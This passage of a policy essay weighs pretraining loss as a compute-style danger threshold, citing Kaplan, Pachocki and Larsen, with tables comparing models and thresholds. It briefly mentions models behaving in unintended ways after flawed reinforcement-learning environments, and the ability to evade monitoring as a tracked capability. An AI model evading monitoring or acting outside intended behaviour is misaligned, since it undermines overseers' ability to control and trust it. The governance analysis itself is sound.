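OpenAI's method of measurement may explain some of this. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of text is small. OpenAI has also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which affects the loss unless someone corrects for it.

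Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, while OpenAI's models improved greatly through reinforcement learning and other post-training. Those slow years make the recent fall look steeper, so loss falling seven times as fast doesn't mean that capability is growing seven times as fast.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar point with OpenAI's own models in December. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the numbers, along with a comparison of three Anthropic models:

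| Models | Pretraining loss | Scores on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1, o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127, 142.5, 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly identical to one another | 130, 133, 140 |

Kaplan concludes that loss tends to show the least a model can do but not the most. That is a serious weakness in a danger threshold, because a regulator can't rule out a danger without knowing the most a model can do. Loss also can't be compared across companies, because each company measures it on its own text and in its own units.

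### Proposals for a common limit

Pachocki, the OpenAI scientist who proposed common limits, acknowledges most of these problems, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the progress made after pretraining. His proposal would combine loss with other measurements, so Kaplan's figures are stronger evidence against a limit on loss alone than against the full proposal.

Kaplan also worries that a limit covering only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on pretraining could therefore push developers towards a more dangerous way of gaining the same capability.

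Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project find it plausible that later training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build more capable systems without breaking the limit.

Larsen and colleagues also expect the limit to create an overhang, a store of unused progress, because researchers would keep finding better methods while it was in force. If a company then broke the agreement, or everyone agreed to lift the limit, capabilities could jump to nearly where they would have been without it. Someone could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to limit research into better pretraining methods too, though that would be harder to check than a single number.

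They still support Pachocki's proposal because the extra time is useful even if some of the progress comes back later, and because developers could improve the rules as people found ways around them. That seems reasonable as long as governments don't treat a limit on loss as a substitute for testing finished models.

Kaplan wants outside auditors inside the companies to check the measures he would track alongside loss, such as the ability to evade monitoring. He links these measures to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days before they use a new frontier model for AI research. The wait would restrict the model's position without reducing its skill, by keeping it away from the work where that skill could most quickly lead to more capable systems.

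The thresholds give different answers for the best models of late 2026:

| Measure | Threshold | Have the best models crossed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Do the whole job of an entry-level AI researcher | Not shown: they beat experts at designing some experiments, but did badly on a whole project |
| Uplift | Help people make known chemical or biological weapons | Yes, for precautionary purposes: Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached it |
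| Uplift | Help people make novel ones | No, in Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5.2 |
| Pace | Double the earlier rate of AI progress | Mythos 5.2 has not, according to its system card, but Anthropic counts the threshold as met because of expected models |
| Training compute | 10²⁵ operations (EU) | Probably, but developers rarely publish the figure |
| Training compute | 10²⁶ operations (California) | Most Claude models released in 2026 have not, if Anthropic's figure covers all their training |
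| Pretraining loss | No agreed limit | There is nothing to cross yet |
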